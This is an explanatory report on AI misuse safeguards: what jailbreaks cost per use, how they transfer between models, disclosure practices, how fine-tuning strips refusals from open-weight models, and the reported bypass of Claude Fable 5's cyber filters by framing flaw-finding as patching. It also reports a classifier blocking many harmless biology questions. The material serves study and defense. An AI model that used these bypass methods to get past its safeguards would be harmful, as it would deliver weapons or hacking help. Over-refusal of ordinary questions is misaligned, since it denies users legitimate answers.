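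Attackers can also use public rankings to find the weakest model. FAR.AI withheld the details of the successful jailbreaks and informed the companies before publication, but it named the models they worked on. The harm is probably small, since someone trying four chatbots in turn would soon discover which is easiest to jailbreak, and the publicity gives the weaker companies a reason to improve. Trying several companies' chatbots may also help an attacker avoid detection, because each company sees only some of the suspicious requests.

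Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best available safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

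## How far one discovered jailbreak carries

FAR.AI's prices measure what an attacker pays to find a jailbreak. Using it afterward costs almost nothing, so how much protection a high price gives depends on how many times attackers can use each jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $14,000 as a lower bound on the price for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At that price, a jailbreak costs $1.40 per use if attackers use it 10,000 times, but $700 per use if the developer patches it after 20 uses.

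The number of times a jailbreak can be used depends on how many harmful requests it works on, how many models it works on, and how long developers take to patch it.

### Detection and the price of a use

Suppose the developer notices each use of a jailbreak with probability q, independently of the others. On average it notices after 1/q uses, which is 20 uses if q is 5% and 10,000 if q is 0.01%. The gap between $700 and $1.40 could therefore come entirely from better monitoring, even if the jailbreak was equally hard to find in both cases.

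Developers also need time to build a fix, and attackers can keep going in the meantime. If C is the price of the discovery, r the number of uses per day and D the days from detection to patch, then roughly

cost per use = C / (1/q + r × D)

If each use of a jailbreak has a 5% chance (q) of being detected, and attackers use it 100 times a day until it is blocked five days after detection, they get an average of 520 uses at about $27 each. Doubling the detection rate barely changes this, because 500 of those uses come after detection. Halving the five-day delay raises the cost to about $52 per use.

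The discoverer can also share the cost by selling the jailbreak. If 100 people buy it, he gets his $14,000 back at $140 each. But each time a buyer uses it, the developer has another chance to notice, so a jailbreak that sells well probably doesn't last long. This gives an attacker with a serious project a reason to keep it to himself.

Cost per use matters most for bulk misuse, such as fraud, and less for a single catastrophic attack. Twenty uses at $700 each total $14,000, which even the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could afford. The bigger obstacle for that attacker is finishing before the developer patches the jailbreak. If he needs 50 answers and the developer notices 5% of uses, he has about an 8% chance of getting them all unnoticed. If the developer notices only 0.01% of uses, his chance is over 99%.

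### Across requests

Even a universal jailbreak doesn't work on everything. Most of the ones Timm and colleagues found by random search worked in only one of the five domains, while the expert's combinations more often covered three or more. Narrow coverage matters more to someone selling jailbreaks than to an attacker who only needs help with chemistry.

Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety non-profit MATS, measured how widely one jailbreak works in *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*. He had written a prompt to generate training data for safety research, and in September 2025 he noticed that it might be misused. In two or three hours, he turned it into a reusable jailbreak, which he hasn't published. He tested it on 23 models from seven companies with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and counted a success only when an automated judge gave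 the answer a perfect score.

Even within one model, the jailbreak worked much better on some requests than on others. With extended reasoning turned down, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers to 26 of the 29 cyber requests (90%) but only 35 of the other 150 (23%). By FAR.AI's 75% standard, the jailbreak was universal on that model for cyberattacks, but not for the full set of requests.

### Across models

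A jailbreak that transfers between models helps an attacker in two ways. The attacker can search for it on a model they run themselves, where nobody can ban them, and then use it on a hosted one. And if it works on models from four developers, it stays useful until the last of them patches it.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) is the best-known demonstration that a jailbreak found on some models can work on others. Zou and colleagues used the parameters of small open-weight models to optimize strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. They worked on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on 2.1% of requests to Claude.

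That kind of transfer has become less dependable. The optimized strings often look like gibberish, so a filter that flags improbable text can catch many of them. Attacks have also transferred inconsistently to the most heavily safety-trained models. *JailBound* (2026) found that attacks built on Qwen 2.5 14B succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less often than on several open-weight models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that images optimized on a small open model barely changed the success rate on GPT-5 (26%, against 24% with no attack) and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30% to 20%.

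In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to explain when a jailbreak transfers from one model to another. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models, and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represents most similarly internally. The similarity score is the number of prompt pairings that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either.

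A jailbreak that worked strongly on one model was more likely to work on another if the two were similar. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was strong between some dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

To make two models more alike, the team then trained Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, which raised their similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. With 100 neighbors per prompt, the number the two models shared rose from about 44 to about 59. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on Qwen worked better on Gemma, and the same happened in two other pairs of models.

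Account monitoring is poorly suited to catching this attack. The attacker sends the target only harmless requests and searches for jailbreaks in a copy of the model on his own machine, so a classifier that looks for weapons questions has nothing to flag. Anthropic found that three companies had collected millions of Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, which suggests that the copying step is feasible at scale. However, all the models in the experiment were open-weight and had no separate classifiers. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers, because an imitation of the model doesn't reproduce a filter that sits outside it.

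Measured transfer also depends on what counts as success. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on AI payment agents built on 14 different models. In the settings where the agent's instructions didn't tell it to comply, only 83 attacks produced an unauthorized payment on at least one model; 43 of those worked on exactly one model, and none worked on more than five.

These counts suggest that an attack that has just worked on one of the 14 models will work on another, chosen at random, roughly 9% of the time. The success rate across all attacks was below 0.4%. An attack that had worked on one model was therefore about 25 times as likely to work on the next, but it still usually failed. Switching models would probably protect a company from a known attack, but *APort Vault* points out that it would provide no general protection.

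Barton-Cooper's jailbreak traveled much further. It took about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four frontier models he tried in 2025, without tuning it to any of them. On the nine most vulnerable of the 23 models, it succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests. These are some of his results, in order of release within each family:

| Model | Success with reasoning off or minimal | Success with reasoning on |
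|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

The same prompt could be useless against one company's newest model and work almost every time against another's. These results come from one run scored by an automated judge, but the differences are too large for a few judging errors to explain.

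The jailbreak combines several techniques that had been public for years, which probably helps it transfer. When Barton-Cooper removed one component, the success rate fell by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models have different weaknesses, and a combination needs to exploit only one. Timm and colleagues likewise found that some techniques raised success rates on both models they broke, while others helped on only one model or in only one domain.

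### How well a patch covers variants

A patch that blocks only the exact prompt is nearly useless, since the attacker can reword the prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer can block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. They put a filter in front of three models, including GPT-4o, and tested it against six known types of jailbreak. For each type, a language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of the examples seen so far, and the team retrained the filter on these and harmless prompts.

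After the defense was given one example of each type of attack, new attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often. Modified versions that the team had held back, such as the same trick with a different code, succeeded 93.6% less often. Without imitations of the examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 imitations per type. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose. A simpler defense, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, did well on the original attacks but noticeably worse on the modified ones.

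If a jailbreak worked half the time before the patch, a modified version would work about 3% of the time afterward, so an attacker would need around 22 independent tries for an even chance of success. That is still easy if failed tries have no consequences, but it's a real obstacle if the developer bans accounts after 20 flagged requests.

However, Peng and colleagues chose the modified versions in advance, and nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works might design around it. Other defenses have passed their designers' own tests and then failed against adaptive attacks, which is a reason to treat 93.6% as an upper estimate.

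*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports similar gains from a filter in commercial use, which its developers retrained over six rounds as new threats appeared. On a new category of political misinformation, the filter's score rose from 21.56 to 98.98 out of 100. It also scored between 92 and 97 on laboratory reproductions of three published jailbreak methods that it had not trained on. But the production attacks had used the same methods, so these scores are further evidence about variants and only weak evidence about unrelated attacks.

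The same study compared it with AdaptiveGuard, a filter that updates itself when it sees unusual traffic. AdaptiveGuard nearly matched it on jailbreaks but scored only 18.80 on the misinformation, because those requests looked ordinary and never triggered an update. Retraining works only on attacks the developer has noticed, and an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private is trying to avoid being noticed. Peng and colleagues add that if one answer can do serious harm, a patch that arrives after the first few uses is too late.

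### Who finds out

Developers notice a public jailbreak quickly because they can read it. Timm and colleagues adapted the public prompts they collected because they expected companies to have patched widely circulated ones. The underlying techniques still worked when reworded. A private jailbreak lasts longer because the developer has to find it in its own traffic or hear about it from someone.

Once a jailbreak is published, anyone can use it until developers patch it, and indefinitely on models that are never patched. Security researchers usually tell the company privately, give it a few months to fix the flaw, and then publish. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that this process barely exists for jailbreaks. Both report jailbreaks to companies, so they know the problem well and have a stake in changing it.

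As of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic were found to offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that his jailbreak had drawn out step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. Grok models later became much more resistant to the jailbreak, but the company hasn't confirmed that it acted on his report.

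Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, so a reporting program isn't the right tool. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng's results support this claim for types of attack that someone has reported. Google's argument still applies to the underlying weakness, because retraining a filter leaves the model behind it as vulnerable as before.

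Companies may also prefer not to know about a danger, because a written record of it could help someone suing them prove negligence. The article suggests that this fear of liability gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered, but it doesn't show that any company has done so for this reason.

It isn't clear whether the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs let participants tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its models. The agreements stop a dangerous prompt from spreading before the fix, but they can also mean that one developer patches the jailbreak while it keeps working on other companies' models. This secrecy does more harm when a jailbreak transfers well.

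Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers report to other affected companies. But it pays nothing, so it can't compete on price with a black-market buyer. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information. Outsiders can't tell how much they share, and have no statistics on how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent body to publish those statistics.

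### The comparison with a software flaw

Their model for such a body is the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has taken reports of software flaws, told every affected company and coordinated the fixes. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. It depends on AI companies being willing to respond.

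The comparison with software fits some jailbreaks well. When many programs include the same faulty component, as with Log4Shell, one exploit works on all of them. One jailbreak's entry in AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists at least 19 affected models from nine companies. Models fine-tuned from the same base are even more like programs that share a component. *One Leak Away* (2025) used signals inside one base model, Llama 2 7B chat, to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had not been trained on. The predictions were right at least about 75% of the time.

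Separately trained models share tendencies rather than code, so nobody can list which ones a jailbreak affects without testing each. A software patch can permanently remove the faulty code, but retraining a filter only lowers the success rate of attacks that resemble its training examples. However, a company that hosts its own model can protect every user at once, whereas the Log4Shell vulnerability remained dangerous wherever someone hadn't installed the update.

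## Safeguards when the attacker holds the weights

A company can retrain a filter for all its users at once only because their requests pass through its machines. Each user of an open-weight model runs a copy on hardware they control, where the developer can't apply classifiers, monitoring or bans. The only safeguards left are the ones the developer trained into the model, and users can change those with further training.

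Release is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because it doesn't control the copies. In the earlier formula for a jailbreak's cost per use, the developer's chance of noticing a use is therefore zero, so the attacker can reuse the jailbreak indefinitely and the cost per use falls toward zero.

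Most attackers won't have to remove the safeguards themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The removal costs below therefore apply to the first attacker, since later ones can copy the result.

### How few examples undo refusal

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples, adjusting the parameters in steps that are each based on a batch. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how much fine-tuning refusal training could withstand. They used 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and counted how many answers an automated judge gave the worst possible harmfulness score.

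Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its share of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama 2 7B chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The smaller attack on Llama 2 used ten examples and five training steps, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a hosted model, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through a paid service. A company that sells such a service can inspect the training data, but data with no harmful content can also damage the safeguards. Fine-tuning on ten such examples raised the model's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%. Fine-tuning on a popular set of ordinary instructions raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%, so customers can damage the safeguards without meaning to. The researchers reported their results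 to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI may have changed the service since.

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Two 2024 studies helped explain what those changes are.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, or points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each model, they found one direction in this space that largely controlled refusal. Removing it from the model's internal representations made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The model's other abilities hardly changed. Safety training had therefore left these models able to answer harmful requests, and refusal mostly controlled whether they did.

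In the other study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that the training mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. A safety-trained model learns to open with a refusal, and after that opening even a model without safety training tends to keep refusing. But if the reply begins some other way, safety training does little to change what follows. This helps explain why so little fine-tuning is enough to undo safety training, since the attacker only has to change how replies begin. The team also trained models to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which made them more robust to some common attacks.

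For an open-weight model, the refusal rate describes how unmodified copies respond. That has some value, since most users never try to change the model, but it is a poor guide to the effort an attacker needs. Llama 2 initially gave harmful answers less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo and held up somewhat better after training on ten examples, but after fifty examples both gave harmful answers at least 80% of the time. Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that training with a single prompt could undo the safety training of 15 open-weight models.

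### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers could respond by training against the attack, as image researchers did with adversarial training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method of this kind called TAR. They first suppress the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Then they repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, and adjust the original parameters so that the simulated attack fails. The objective is

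min over θ of λ₁ × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and attack(θ) is those parameters after the simulated attack. L_TR is high when the attacker has recovered the knowledge, L_retain is high when the model has lost ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative weight. E is the average over different attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Its questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not hazardous themselves. Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions with no defense and 28.1% with TAR. Averaged over 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the model with TAR scored 35.2%, while models with four other defenses scored 61% to 66%. TAR also lowered the model's score on general questions outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%.

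TAR did much less to protect refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then re-tested the biosecurity version of TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reran three of the original attacks five times each, shuffling the training examples differently every time. The scores that TAR's developers had reported fell within the range of the new results. But for every attack, the highest-scoring of the five runs recovered a score above 60%, close to the undefended model's.

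The best run matters more than the average one because an attacker with the weights can start again from a fresh copy whenever a run fails. If an attack works one time in five, the attacker needs five runs on average to get a permanently unlocked model.

Averaging over different attacks can mislead in the same way. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 attacks on the biosecurity model were variations on one approach with the same dataset. Only two used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes a small part of the model, and both largely broke the defense. As a hypothetical example, if 26 attacks left the score at 28% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 31%. That would look like a near-complete success for the defense, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

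The re-test also cast doubt on whether the knowledge had been removed. Fine-tuning on data that contained none of the suppressed material largely restored the biosecurity score. The team found the same weakness in RepNoise, a defense for Llama 2 7B chat meant to remove harmful information. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In the re-test, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

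TAR probably resisted fine-tuning partly by making the first few training steps unstable, and a steadier training setup overcame this. Image defenses that disrupted the attacker's gradients without removing the adversarial examples worked in much the same way.

TAR also damaged the model in ways its developers' tests had missed. The model's score on grade-school mathematics dropped from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions about biology. Qi and colleagues accept that such defenses may still make attacks harder for some attackers. They would like developers to state exactly which attacks a defense covers, much as a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The revised TAR paper, which thanks several of the re-testers, claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, down from the 5,000 that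 Qi and colleagues quote from the earlier version.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If safety training only hides dangerous knowledge, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. This would come closer to the case that Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not cover, a model with no harmful behavior to bring out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology.

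The filter first checks each document for terms on a list. The strictest version drops any document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviews the flagged documents in the last part of training and keeps those it labels harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the test can overstate what a model knows. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On a version of the test that didn't let models compare the answer options, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The team found no loss of general ability in the filtered models.

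They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by earlier methods, which attackers had undone within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly disabled another defense in the same experiment, didn't help the attacker at all. Because a filtered model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it rather than recover knowledge the model already has.

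The fine-tuning took little computing in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the real obstacle may be good training data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that collecting suitable data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Data that is actually dangerous could be even harder to get. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker needs, and once someone publishes a suitable dataset, everyone else can use it for free.

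An attacker can also skip the retraining and put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models resist this attack, though adaptive attacks defeated that defense on every request in Nasr and colleagues' tests. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

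O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about a single fact but a weaker one about a long project, where a novice needs help choosing what to read and applying it. Casper and colleagues think that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may be worse at searching for information on it, as human novices are, but they know of no direct test in large models.

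Filtering works on precise scientific knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but it does not reliably make a model less toxic or less willing to comply with harmful requests. It may also fail to remove offensive hacking skills, which are difficult to separate from the skills that defenders need. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they suspect that success depends on the details of how a developer does it.

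### What removal costs

The table compares the cost of getting the behavior that each defense is meant to prevent, first without the defense and then with it:

| Defense | Cost without the defense | Resistance its developers reported | Cheapest way past it in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | None | 1.8% harmful answers before fine-tuning | Ten examples, under $0.20 |
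| RepNoise (Llama 2 7B chat) | 10 to 50 harmful examples | Up to 10,000 harmful examples | 100 harmless examples |
| TAR (Llama 3 8B) | None | Hundreds of fine-tuning steps | Up to five runs of 1,000 steps |
| Data filtering (6.9-billion-parameter model) | None | 10,000 steps, about $200, plus the cost of the data | The missing text in the prompt, with no fine-tuning |

Five runs against TAR would cost about $100 at the forum post's price of roughly two cents a step, or a few hundred dollars if the re-test's larger batches raised the price in proportion. Casper and colleagues say thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. All these sums are well below FAR.AI's lower bound for a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

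Removing safeguards from larger models would cost more. If the price of a step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, 10,000 steps on a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $29,000, nearly the whole budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice. But nobody knows how the number of steps changes with size. The forum post's author considers this question decisive for safeguards of this kind and knew of no rigorous study of it. Many large models use only part of their parameters for each token, which would lower the price of a step.

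Research in 2026 has mostly widened the range of attacks that a defense has to face. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised the attack success rate against safeguarded open-weight models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that users who run their own copy of a model can often manipulate its prompts or internal signals more easily than they can retrain it. Evidence that a model resists a given number of fine-tuning steps therefore does not show that it resists other attacks.

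Two new testing frameworks aim to make such claims easier to compare. Earlier studies each used their own attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. *TamperTest* scores a model's behavior throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after, so it would distinguish a defense that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 900. A test that checks the model only after 1,000 steps would give the same result for both.

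According to Casper and colleagues, the strongest resistance that outside testers have confirmed is still several hundred fine-tuning steps, although developers often claim thousands. Because safeguards are so easy to remove, the most useful thing a developer can publish about an open-weight model is how dangerous it is without them, but few developers do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers had tested this rigorously, and Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests run before its release.

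### Whether the lag limits the harm

A common reply is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so an attacker who removes their safeguards gains only capabilities that better-protected models had some time earlier. For example, by the time an open model can find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders have had months to find and fix those flaws with a closed one. This delay is the "adaptation buffer" that the UK AI Security Institute hopes strong safeguards will widen.

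The reply depends on how long the lag is and what defenders can do with it. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates of 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months in May 2026. Four months is long enough to patch a lot of widely used software. It is probably too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine, and nobody can change the chemistry of a nerve agent.

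A lag also doesn't indicate whether the trailing model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. An open model four months behind would have reached Opus 4's general level of capability in September 2025, and one 12 months behind would have reached it in May 2026. On either estimate, open models of comparable general capability now exist.

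This doesn't prove that anyone can get the same help from the open models. Anthropic acted as a precaution, and the lag is an average over general ability, which may not match ability in biology. A developer that carefully filtered its training data could be further behind there. Still, these are reasons to test the open models directly, and the lag is a poor substitute for such a test.

The lag also limits how much safeguards on closed models help. If the four-month estimate is right, strong safeguards on a hosted model keep a given capability from a patient attacker for about that long, plus the time needed to set up an open model of similar ability. Gleave's prediction that misuse would move to open-weight models follows from this. The safeguards protect better against attackers who can't wait or who need the latest capability.

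Open-weight developers can lengthen the delay themselves. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, starting with hosted or restricted access, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still withdraw the model.

### If someone steals a closed model

Stealing a closed model's weights would remove the lag. The thief would have the same access as a user of an open model, but to the most capable system available. The model's refusals would be the only remaining safeguard, and the fine-tuning results suggest that the thief could remove them cheaply.

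The attacker would still need hardware to run the model. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte of memory, or about eight high-end chips, which a criminal group could rent. Stealing the weights is harder, so the most likely thieves are probably states or insiders. A state might keep the model to itself, whereas a public leak would give it to everyone. In a small precedent for such a leak, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

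The safety margin of a hosted model therefore depends on the security of its weights as well as its resistance to jailbreaks. An attacker will choose whichever is easiest: jailbreaking the model, stealing it, or waiting for an open equivalent. Novices can't steal the weights, so weight security doesn't affect the margin against them. A state can easily afford a $14,000 jailbreak, but it might value theft much more, because stolen weights allow unlimited use that the company can't observe.

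Data filtering is the only defense discussed here that would keep much of its value after a theft, because the thief would have to teach the model the missing subject or supply the text himself. O'Brien and colleagues say that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but that none has given precise details of what it removed or how well this worked. Closed developers also have a reason to limit filtering, since scientists are paying customers. As a compromise, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let a filtered model consult it only for trusted users, since the model can still use information in its prompt. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database.

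## What happened when deployed safeguards were breached

Unlike an open-weight model, Claude Fable 5 is hosted by Anthropic, so every layer of safeguards was in place when the company released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later it was offline worldwide, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity filters and the US government had responded with an export-control order. People familiar with the details still disagree about whether Fable's threshold margin failed.

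### The buffer around Fable 5

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so its safeguards had to keep ordinary users from using the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort security requests into four categories. Prohibited requests include writing ransomware. High-risk dual-use requests include writing exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Finding flaws that other models can already find counts as low-risk dual use, and debugging or patching known flaws counts as benign.

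Anthropic wants the classifiers to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. It also lets them block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Those extra blocks are the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so the user usually still gets an answer.

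In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". Fortune (2026) reported the company's early figure that at least 95% of sessions ran without a switch to the older model, so up to one session in twenty had a request blocked. If a session has ten requests (an illustrative number) and blocks fall at random, at most about 0.5% of requests were blocked. The final design in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ tests refused 0.05% of traffic, a tenth of that upper bound.

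The classifier's blocks varied widely by subject. In an informal test, someone publishing as seconds0 gave 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, but it blocked 73% of those in virology and all of those in high-school biology.

This is a small sample from one moment, but the ordering is odd. A threshold margin depends on the classifier's score rising with danger. If a school biology question scores higher than a virology question, lowering the cut-off adds a lot of over-refusal without reliably catching more dangerous requests. Anthropic later loosened these filters. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing,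 so Anthropic had evidently decided it could do without most of them.

### From a research report to an export order

*Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) describes tests of Fable by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its cloud computing. It relies on an account by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and reviewed the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but wrote patches when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. Because the model had to find the flaws to patch them, an attacker could use the same approach to locate flaws. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

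According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies had also called by Friday morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and, without detailing the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived that afternoon, and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

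Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology before this order. The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had put remote access to cloud software outside export control. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

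The government was mainly concerned about the model behind the filter. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The next day, David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, claimed that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that any bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious. An official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos.

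In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the flaws found during the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

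The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release. Only Sacks and unnamed officials have said that Amodei refused to act. Anthropic and the government were already in conflict over the military's use of the company's models, although Sacks denied that this influenced the order.

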